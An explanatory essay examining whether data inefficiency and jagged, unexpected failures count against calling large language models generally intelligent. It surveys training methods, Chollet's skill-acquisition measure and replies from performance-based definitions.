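# Data inefficiency and unexpected failures as an objection to calling language models generally intelligent

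## What the objection says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models write software, solve hard mathematics problems and converse on nearly any subject. Some scholars have concluded that machines already have general intelligence, including four at the University of California San Diego whose case Erika Johnson describes for the university. General intelligence has no agreed definition, but it is roughly the ability to handle many kinds of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. People have this ability, but a chess program does not.

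One objection to calling language models generally intelligent is that they learn from far more text than any person could read or hear, and still fail in ways that their successes would not lead anyone to expect. People who make this objection hold that such a system is not a general intelligence, or at least not a reliable one.

### How developers make a language model

Software first splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word, because a common word is usually one token but a rare word is usually several. The model is a long calculation that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training a model means setting them.

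Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains it in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) using the sentence opening "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model gives "deserved" or "expected" a high probability of coming next and "grapes" a very low one. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word, then a separate program calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. This process repeats through a huge collection of web pages, books and transcripts.

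The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the aim of this stage as making the training text as probable as possible. With the sign reversed, that quantity is the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

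Each term in the loss depends on the probability that the model assigned to one token, given all the tokens before it. The term is close to zero if the model rated the token as very likely, and it grows as that probability falls. Nobody chooses which facts or skills the model acquires. Its parameters come to encode grammar, arithmetic and the plots of novels because these help it predict the next token.

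A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. These are typically pairs of an instruction and a good response, and the loss now counts only the tokens of the response.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks differs from both because the model has no finished answer to copy. It makes many attempts at a problem, such as a piece of mathematics or a program to write. A separate program marks each attempt by comparing the result with a known answer or by running the code. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts with good marks more probable. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes sixteen attempts per task, on tasks that range from mathematics and coding to web search and office work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026)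 explains that all its tasks can be checked automatically and unambiguously, which avoids the need to train a second model as a judge and the errors such a judge would make.

In reinforcement learning, a model usually gets a score only at the end of a task. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score, and that this one score must then serve as the training signal for every step. The model must also have some chance of success to begin with, or there is nothing to reinforce. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) gives this as a reason developers also need so many worked examples from human experts.

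In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) document the whole training sequence for two Swiss models with public data and code. They extended the pretraining of an earlier model, fine-tuned the result, applied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and finally trained the models to give preferred kinds of response. The later stages can repeat for frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning on the model's own best answers, and then more reinforcement learning.

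### Learning without a change of parameters

Each of these stages changes the parameters. Developers normally leave them unchanged after release, and the essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (2025) concludes that a released model "can never learn anything new". That is right if learning means changing the parameters, but released models pick things up all the time without such changes.

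*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" for a model picking up a task from instructions or examples in its input text. In one test, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word. The researchers gave it some solved cases followed by an unsolved one to complete. It did better with more solved cases, and the improvement was steeper in larger models. The models' parameters did not change during the test. Fine-tuning a model for a single task, by contrast, typically took thousands of examples at the time, and sometimes hundreds of thousands.

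A model with fixed parameters can learn from examples in the text so far, because its output depends on that text as well as on the parameters. The examples change the intermediate results of the calculation. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) attributes this learning to the attention mechanism, the part of the model that lets it use earlier tokens when processing each token. The effect lasts as long as the examples remain in the text the model is processing. A new session without them starts from the same parameters as before.

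Researchers dispute whether the model learns the task from the examples or only uses them to identify a task it had already seen in pretraining. Brown and colleagues meant their definition of in-context learning to cover both. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) leans towards identification, while granting that "some form of learning evidently takes place".

### Two kinds of sample efficiency

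Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If two students become equally good at chess but one played far fewer games, that student learned more efficiently. The comparison only makes sense if it specifies the skill, the level and the point from which counting starts, since a student who already plays another board game has some relevant experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* emphasizes the starting point, because the same type of model can look very inefficient when it learns from scratch and very efficient when it adapts after pretraining.

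Language models learn in two ways, so they have two sample efficiencies. Training efficiency is sample efficiency when learning changes the parameters. It is low for skills such as turning old files into polished Word documents, an example that *The data black hole at the center of AI* takes from the advertisements of companies that supply training data. To train such a skill into a model, developers pay specialists to produce examples and marking schemes, and the model then works through each practice task many more times than a student who does a textbook exercise once or twice.

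In-context efficiency is sample efficiency for learning within one session. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a frontier model often uses a new notation correctly after seeing one example, which suggests that it can learn efficiently in context.

Human learning doesn't divide cleanly in this way. Someone who learns a notation in the morning will usually still have some grasp of it the next day, without needing a second, much more laborious method to retain it. A language model could be efficient at one kind of learning and inefficient at the other, so when someone calls these models inefficient learners, it helps to ask which kind they mean.

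### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Language models need far more data than people do to reach a comparable level of skill.
2. A general intelligence learns new things from little data.
3. The models' dependence on data also shows in failures that nobody would predict from their successes.
4. Therefore, language models are not general intelligences.

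The data gap is the ratio in premise 1. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that language models are trained on roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a child receives.

That figure concerns the data used to make a model, whereas premise 2 is about learning *new* things. A learner could need an enormous amount of data at first and then pick up every further skill from a handful of examples. It would have a huge data gap and still satisfy premise 2. To rule this case out, the objection needs premise 1 to hold for later learning as well. Patel's essay claims that it does. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but a model, on Patel's account, needs something like that even after pretraining.

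Premise 2 relies on a particular view of intelligence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses the word only for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly and parsimoniously, with concepts that the learner can easily modify and reuse for new purposes. Someone with that capacity does not need a new set of examples whenever the task changes.

Premise 3 contains two claims, and someone could accept the first but reject the second. The first is that models fail in ways that surprise people. Mitchell asks how a system that outdoes people at advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary school problems, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points to small changes to a task that disrupt models but not people. In 2025, Sutskever gave the example of a coding assistant that fixes a bug but introduces a second one and, when the user complains, fixes the second but brings back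 the first. This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, meaning that success on one task does not predict success on tasks that people see as similar or easier. The second claim is that these failures result from the way models depend on data, so that a model does well where its training supplied plenty of relevant examples and badly where it did not.

If premise 1 covers new learning, the conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 alone, without the failures. People who make the objection explain the role of the failures in different ways, so it is best to treat them as holding three different objections.

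### Three versions of the objection

In the definitional version of the objection, efficient learning is part of what "intelligence" means. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, applies this to language models and concludes that a system that is bad at learning may have particular abilities worth calling intelligent, but its intelligence is narrow. This version doesn't depend on the failures, because a model that never made a mistake would still fall short if it had needed an enormous amount of data to learn each skill.

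This version of the objection succeeds only if learning efficiency is the right test of general intelligence, which its defenders have to show. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes skill-acquisition definitions from performance definitions, which are based on how well a system does across tasks. Defenders also need a standard for "efficient". The same paper takes the standard in Chollet's family of definitions to be an ordinary person facing a novel puzzle, and the comparison depends on how much data each needs. Finally, models have to fall short of the standard on the relevant kind of efficiency. If learning within a session counts, low training efficiency is not enough to show that they do.

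The evidential version of the objection is that a model that needed so much data has probably learned something shallower than a person has, even where the two perform alike. It makes no claim about what "intelligent" means. Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for ten thousand hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for a hundred hours and also does very well. Asked which will have the better career, Patel picks the second. Sutskever agrees and compares the models to the first.

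The shallower thing might be a vast collection of "special cases". *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports the suggestion that models mainly store such cases and reuse patterns from them, while people form compact abstractions. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* makes a similar guess. Models hold many more facts than a person does, even though they have far fewer parameters than the brain has connections, so perhaps they store what they learn in a form that takes less room but is harder to apply in new ways.

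This version needs deep and shallow learning to differ in something besides the amount of data used, such as how a learner copes with cases unlike those it trained on. Otherwise "shallow" just means "inefficient". It also assumes that a machine that needs more practice understands less deeply. That inference seems natural for two students with similar brains, but a machine may need a lot of data for some other reason. The unexpected failures count as evidence here because shallow learning would lead one to expect them. But this kind of evidence can only make the conclusion more or less probable, and direct observation of how models handle unfamiliar problems could outweigh it.

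The reliability version of the objection is that language models' failures make them unsafe to depend on, whether or not we call them intelligent. Mitchell raises the practical question behind it when she asks what we can trust the models to do and how closely we need to supervise them. This version leaves out premise 2 and the original conclusion, so someone who thinks that language models are general intelligences can accept it without contradiction.

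The objection holds only if the failures persist in current frontier models and matter in the work people give them. The failures must also be hard to foresee or catch, because a tool that fails often but always in the same known way can still be usable once people learn to work around the fault. Finally, data inefficiency must cause the failures. If they have another cause, such as poorly chosen training tasks, the models may be just as unreliable, but the objection has little to do with how efficiently they learn.

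## The case that intelligence means learning from little data

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019, the year before GPT-3 came out. At the time, AI researchers mostly judged progress by how well a program performed a particular task, such as playing chess or a video game. Chollet thought this was a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can get almost any level of skill at a fixed task without making a program that can do anything else. They can work out good answers themselves and write them into the program, or train it on so many examples that it has little left to figure out. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the puzzle tests Chollet designed, says that developers who do either "buy" skill.

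### Chollet's ratio

Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, which he calls the scope. On this view, a system can be intelligent only relative to a scope. For a human-like general intelligence, the scope is roughly everything people can learn to do.

Efficiency then depends on the system's priors and its experience. Its priors are whatever it knows or assumes before it starts the task, including anything the programmers wrote in. Chollet measures experience as information rather than hours or tokens, so data counts only to the extent that it is relevant to the task and contains something the learner has not yet absorbed. A gardening book, for example, adds nothing to a learner's experience of chess. A repeated chess lesson counts again if the learner failed to take it in the first time.

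The data gap compares amounts of text, and most of what a language model reads is irrelevant to any one task. The gap is therefore different from the quantity in Chollet's definition. Someone who infers a low score on Chollet's measure from the data gap has to argue that the relevant part of the data is also much larger than what a person gets.

The last ingredient is generalization difficulty, or how far the test differs from what the learner met in training. If the best solution to the training cases also works on the test, the difficulty is zero, and the learner gets no credit for passing. In simplified notation,

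$$\text{intelligence} \approx \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right].$$

Chollet's full formula also weights the tasks by their value and averages over the different courses of training that could lead to the skill. It measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. There is no general method for finding that length, so nobody can calculate the ratio for a real language model. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a fair test should control for.

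Suppose that two programs learn an unfamiliar board game until each wins half its matches against the same club player. Their skill is equal, so call it 1. Both start with 1 unit of priors, and the matches are equally unlike their practice games, with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Program A needed 1 unit of experience and program B needed 19. (The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.)

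$$A: \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 + 1} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad B: \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 + 19} = 0.025$$

A scores ten times as high as B, although someone who only watched the matches would rate the programs equal. The difference would be larger if B's many practice games had included nearly every position that came up in the matches. B's generalization difficulty might then be 0.1, which would lower its score to 0.005.

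But suppose A's programmers had written most of a winning strategy into it, so that its priors were 19 units instead of 1. A's score would then fall to 0.025, the same as B's original score. A big difference in experience therefore shows a big difference in intelligence only if the two learners started with similar priors. This is why so much of the argument about children and language models concerns what children start with.

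ARC Prize draws a short definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Chollet's work: a system that can learn as efficiently as people do. A system can't meet this definition through knowledge or skill alone, however much it has. Not everyone who likes Chollet's measure would go that far. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. If it is only one manifestation, then learning inefficiently is a serious weakness in a system but doesn't settle whether the system is intelligent.

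### Why learning might matter to someone who only cares about skill

Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an answer to the possible objection that Chollet has just chosen a definition and that people want AI to do good work. Bouchard argues that when we say a person has a skill, we imply that they can adapt when circumstances change. A professional player of the strategy game StarCraft II may lose a few games to a bizarre new tactic but will then work out a response. A program that cannot do this doesn't have the same skill, even if it wins just as often against familiar tactics.

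Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for, by Bouchard's figure, 60,000 years of game time. A professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so Bouchard concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The exact ratio is doubtful. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* puts AlphaStar's self-play at 13,300 years, which would reduce the ratio to a little under 600. That is still a very large difference, and Bouchard's estimate of the human's practice time is generous.

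Bouchard expects AlphaStar would do well in a five-game match, but a professional who played it a hundred times over a month would learn its habits and start to beat it. The evidence for this is thin, though some top players have guessed that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few opponents kept playing it and learned to beat it. But the conceptual point doesn't depend on AlphaStar. If most jobs involve new software, colleagues and problems, then someone who cares only about job performance will also care about learning from little data.

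However, AlphaStar is not a language model and had no equivalent of in-context learning. Bouchard's argument applies to language models only if in-context learning is too weak or too brief for the changes that real work involves.

### Skills added one at a time

Chollet's paper predates ChatGPT, but Patel applies a similar standard to today's models in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He takes sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and says it isn't clear that training efficiency has improved much over the last few years. He thinks models have become better mainly because developers have given them more, better and broader data.

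Patel thinks reinforcement learning is much like training on supplied examples, even though the model makes its own attempts and nobody gives it the answers, because the successful attempts are in effect new training data that developers have manufactured with computing power. He compares the result to Frankenstein's monster, sewn together from a vast number of carefully made examples.

If Patel is right, we should be careful about what we infer from a model's range of skills. A person who can draft a securities filing, write market research and fix software must be a quick learner, because nobody lives long enough to master all of these by repetition alone. A language model doesn't have that limit, so its ability to draft a securities filing may show only that specialists produced a lot of training material on securities filings. Adding fifty more skills in the same way would show only that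 there was training material for those too. In Chollet's ratio, each addition raises skill, but it also raises experience and lowers generalization difficulty, so the score need not go up.

Patel offers indirect evidence that data drives progress. The research group Epoch AI reported that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel points out that a rival can collect data from a closed model by sending it questions and saving the answers, but cannot see its design or training methods. If those mattered most, rivals should find it harder to catch up. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because rival companies also read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so good training methods may spread quickly too.

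In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever illustrates the same idea by comparing two students of competitive programming, one who practised for ten thousand hours and one who needed only a hundred. He likens models to an extreme version of the first student. Developers gather every competition problem they can find, generate variations to get more, and train the model on all of them. The model learns to use every standard algorithm readily, and Sutskever finds it unsurprising that this preparation doesn't carry over to other work.

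Patel then asked what the other student had been doing before those hundred hours. Sutskever replied that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. His answer leaves open whether the student had a better way of learning or had arrived with years of useful experience in mathematics and puzzles. The comparison shows that equal results can hide unequal abilities, but it doesn't show whether people differ from models in how they learn or in their prior experience.

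Later in the interview, Sutskever says the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", where generalizing means doing well in situations unlike those in training. He calls this "super obvious" and supports it with a comparison to teenagers rather than a measurement. He says a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

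Sutskever also uses this idea to argue that AI developers should aim to build something like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. People often describe AGI as a system that can do every job, but he says a human being would not meet that standard, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by continuing to learn. His position is close to Chollet's, although he reaches it by considering what would be useful and not by defining a word.

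### Failures that successes don't predict

Patel and Sutskever start from how models learn, while Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review starts from how they fail. Models may answer a question correctly, then get it wrong when it is reworded in a way that means the same to a person. They can summarize a real book accurately and then summarize a nonexistent one just as confidently. Mitchell describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect how many he has, but all the models did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

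Those models are old now, and Mitchell's case relies more on her claim that puzzling failures have continued as the systems have progressed, and on what she infers from them. Among people, skill at one task is a fairly good guide to skill at similar tasks, and exams depend on this. A bar exam covers only a small part of what a lawyer does, but we accept the result because someone who can answer those questions can usually handle related ones.

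Mitchell argues that this inference may fail for language models, because exams for people are designed for candidates who haven't memorized thousands of books and large parts of the internet. GPT-4, for instance, did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. It had probably seen the earlier problems or very similar ones. So however intelligence is defined, training on this much data makes a good score less informative about what else the system can do.

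Mitchell concludes that whatever internal models of the world language models have are unlike ours, and that current tests are a bad basis for deciding how far to trust language models. This is more modest than the claim that they are not intelligent. An unhuman intelligence could still be a general one. To get from Mitchell's evidence to the stronger conclusion, one would need to add something like Sutskever's claim that the failures reflect a basic inability to generalize. She also takes seriously the view that language models are a cultural technology like the library or the printing press, in which case the question of whether they are generally intelligent would not arise.

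### Different conclusions from the same diagnosis

People who think current models lack some basic ability to learn disagree sharply about what will happen next.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack this core and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering work. He cites the human brain as evidence that the core exists. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, yet people with brains of that one design invented farming, science and rockets without anyone modifying the design for the purpose. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by practising for a few hours, without needing a new kind of brain.

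Byrnes has clarified that he thinks it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours behind the wheel with all the driving data behind a self-driving car, because the teenager also has years of other experience. He argues instead that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of eighteen years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in thirty hours. He thinks car companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, since that would have been far easier than what they did.

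Byrnes finds the prospect of such an algorithm frightening. He guesses, based largely on his views about what the brain computes, that it could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. He also expects that getting from its first impressive results to an AI far more capable than people would take very little research. He thinks AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but admits that nobody really knows.

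Bouchard also thinks that something fundamental is missing, but therefore expects AGI to take a long time. In the 2025 post, Bouchard gives it less than a one in a thousand chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Bouchard argues that more data and computing power won't make up for slow learning, partly because many skills, such as psychotherapy and private negotiation, leave few records to train on. Bouchard also claimed that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That claim no longer holds, since AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. The argument about slow learning doesn't depend on this claim, but the claim was Bouchard's most striking evidence that models cannot go beyond their training data.

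The data gap by itself doesn't favor either forecast. It may show that an ingredient is missing, but not how long people will take to find it. In the companion post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency, generalization and reliability among the problems that researchers must solve first, and says that the time needed is hard to predict. That view is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with odds of a thousand to one. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that if someone does invent a better approach, the delay between the idea and a very capable system could be short, because AI companies already own the computing power to scale it up.

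Patel still expects current models to be enormously valuable. It wouldn't make sense to train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. But a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford very wasteful training, at least for tasks that many customers share. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems far from the training data every day. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he still expected AGI within "the next decade or two".

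Sutskever thinks the way people learn proves that a machine could learn that way too. This makes him hopeful about the missing ingredient, while much the same reasoning worries Byrnes. Sutskever allows that building such a machine might be harder than it looks if neurons do more computation than we think.

### The facts the case depends on

All of these arguments except Mitchell's require that people learn much more efficiently than models, even after a fair comparison of priors. If evolution, the senses or earlier learning give people most of what they need, then counting words or hours exaggerates the difference, just as program A's score was misleading until we knew about its built-in strategy. The arguments also require that a large gap remain in what models learn after pretraining, even with in-context learning.

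Patel's argument also depends on training in one skill doing little for others. If practice at mathematics made a model noticeably quicker to learn law, the comparison to a sewn-together monster would be wrong. Bouchard's forecast holds only if larger models and more training of the current kind leave the gap mostly in place, and Patel has a calculation that he thinks shows this for larger models. Mitchell's argument holds only if surprising failures persist in frontier models. Those failures support the objection about data only if they also result from how models depend on data.

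The argument also depends on sample efficiency being a single ability, an assumption that is easy to miss because the term suggests it. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* mentions learning to drive, settling into a new job and spotting the trick in a hard mathematics problem, and raises the question of whether these are the same skill. If they are not, a model could learn some things faster than people and others far more slowly, and there would be no single answer to whether it learns as efficiently as we do.

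## The reply that how a skill was learned does not matter

Chollet, Patel and Sutskever all count inefficient learning against a system's intelligence. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that machines already have general intelligence in a *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). They accept that language models learn inefficiently but deny that this makes them less intelligent.

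### Inferring intelligence from behavior

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of a general intelligence as something that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Because no individual person can do all of these, Chen and colleagues drop several demands people often make of machines. Johnson lists perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking and superhuman ability. Chen and colleagues still require breadth, meaning abilities in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. They don't think general intelligence has an exact boundary, but people clearly qualify, while a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, even though it beats people at arithmetic.

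Since we can't observe intelligence directly, Chen and colleagues propose looking for it in machines as we look for it in each other. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their remark that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". We go by what people say and do and by the problems they solve. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and they think the same should hold for machines.

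Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The first requires a system to read, write and hold an adequate conversation. They consider this tier passed. Johnson mentions a study from March 2025 in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Chen and colleagues think frontier models had passed this tier too by February 2026. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They don't insist on it, because hardly any people would pass.

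None of the tiers refers to how much data a system needed to reach it. Johnson reports their view that speed and efficiency may result from general intelligence but are not part of what it is.

### The chess master

Chen and colleagues discuss sample efficiency in a short passage that the philosopher Elisa Freschi quotes in the discussion at Daily Nous. They grant that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data, but they say this does "not necessarily mean a different level of intelligence". A chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who reached it in one year.

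This is true, and it answers one bad argument, that a model can't really prove a theorem because it needed too many examples to learn how. Someone who argues this confuses how the model learned with what it can do now. If the model can prove the theorem, it can do so however much text it was trained on.

But the example only shows that the two players are equally good at chess. Suppose both now take up shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and we must bet on who will be better after a month. Their equal chess ratings give us no reason to prefer either, but most of us would back the player who mastered chess in a year. We might lose the bet, since the slow player may have started at the age of five without a teacher, and the fast one may have come to chess after years of other board games. Still, the time each player took to learn chess is some evidence of how they would do at a new game.

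The comparison therefore works if intelligence is like skill at chess, a finished ability that we can test directly, but not if it includes the ability to take up a new game. The definition that Chen and colleagues start from seems to include that ability. Learning a card game from its rules is a cognitive task that people do, and so is learning how a new employer's business works over several months. A system that can't do such things lacks part of what the definition requires. Chen and colleagues can set aside the amount of data used in pretraining, but they still have to consider how well the finished model learns.

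Freschi objects instead to the difference in scale. The two chess players differ by a factor of ten, whereas the data gap is a factor of ten thousand or more. If one chess player needed ten thousand years to learn what another learned in one, we would wonder whether the two were learning in the same way at all. Freschi thinks the easiest explanation is that a baby recognizes patterns while a model relies on sheer quantity of data. Another participant, David Duffy, doubted that the gap makes the two kinds of learning incommensurable, and Joshua Harris replied that it is at least strong evidence that they are. Even if Harris is right, a different way of learning might lead to an equally good grasp of the subject.

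How a skill was learned might also affect the finished skill. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He says law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges sometimes decide partly on grounds of policy or politics but mention only the legal grounds in their opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions isn't exposed to the other grounds. Another participant answered that this is ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it is still a problem for a client who wants to know how a court will rule.

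### Definitions based on performance

Two well-known definitions of intelligence based on performance only partly support Chen and colleagues. They leave out the data used to make a system but still give a lot of weight to learning.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the first, *Universal Intelligence*, in 2007. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls it the best case he knows of for a universal notion of intelligence. Legg and Hutter measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The score is

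$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of environments that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. As with Chollet's ratio, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

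The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to find out while its rewards are being counted. Suppose it has a hundred rounds to pull any of ten levers, only one of which gives a reward, a hundredth of a point per pull. An agent that tries each lever in turn and stays with the one that gives a reward will earn at least 0.91. An agent that spends sixty rounds without reward before settling on the right lever will earn 0.40. Neither score depends on whether the agent's makers trained it on one book or on the whole internet. But an agent that learns slowly after the start loses reward in almost every environment it doesn't already know.

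Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a more practical test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test scores ten areas of ability, taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, at up to ten points each, for a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but less than half for visual processing and for speed. It got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it in a later session.

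GPT-5 is an old model now, so its scores matter less than the fact that the list includes memory for new things. A system could have every finished skill in the expert tier and still fall well short of this definition because it doesn't keep what it learns.

A total score can also hide a very uneven profile, such as ten points for mathematics and none for memory. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. It concludes that the answer to the comment's question may be yes in one sense and no in another, which seems sensible for a system with such uneven scores.

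### A machine that looks up its answers

Other critics deny that intelligence can be inferred from behavior. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues at Daily Nous that the opening definition fails immediately, because a big enough look-up table could handle any task that involves typing and reading. Ned Block made such a machine famous in a 1981 paper. Its builders write down every possible conversation up to some length and store a sensible reply at each point. When someone types a message, the machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the stored reply. It would converse as well as its builders do, but only by looking up entries. Maudlin says that only its programmers were intelligent.

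Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{1000}$, or roughly $10^{4699}$, possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the visible universe contains only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin considers this beside the point, since the example is about what the word "intelligent" means. He is right about that. If an unintelligent thing could in principle produce the right behavior, then intelligence is not the same as producing it.

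Chen and colleagues can accept this and still defend their main argument. They say that we *infer* intelligence from behavior, and a good inference doesn't need to hold in every imaginable case. When we see wet streets, we infer that it has rained, although a fleet of water trucks could also have wet them.

Maudlin replies that an inference of this kind should take account of everything we know, and we know a lot about where a model's answers come from. He compares this to buying an apple. A quick look is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have been working hard to make objects that look like apples. Similarly, a good answer is strong evidence of intelligence when it comes from an unaided person, but weaker evidence when it comes from a machine built to produce such answers.

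I think this is the best point against Chen and colleagues because it uses their own method. If a model's behavior counts as evidence, so does how the model learned it. As Mitchell argues about exams, a correct answer is weaker evidence when the training data may have included something similar.

A good answer is weaker evidence of intelligence if the model could have stored it, which is a serious possibility for a standard exam problem. But a model has at most some trillions of parameters, so it can't store a separate reply to every text it can respond to sensibly. It has to use patterns that carry over from one text to another. Maudlin says that language models only prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be smaller than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show. A lookup table of replies seems clearly unintelligent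 because it only retrieves a stored reply, whereas a language model processes the question.

Some participants at Leiter Reports worry that models only interpolate, meaning that they can fill in between their training examples but can't go beyond them. Another participant points out that this is hard to test, because texts can vary in so many ways that nearly every new input falls outside the range of the training examples in some respect. The same participant cites research on the inner workings of models, including work on what Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls induction heads. These are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Because this works even for sequences that weren't in the training data, it is closer to a general procedure than to an entry in a lookup table, though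 it is very simple and nobody would call it intelligent by itself.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply later published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and judge them by their outputs. He argues that we don't fully understand how human minds work, so we have no explanation of what people do other than intelligence. But we do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens by statistical optimization, and this explains their behavior without appeal to intelligence. To establish that a machine is intelligent, he says, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

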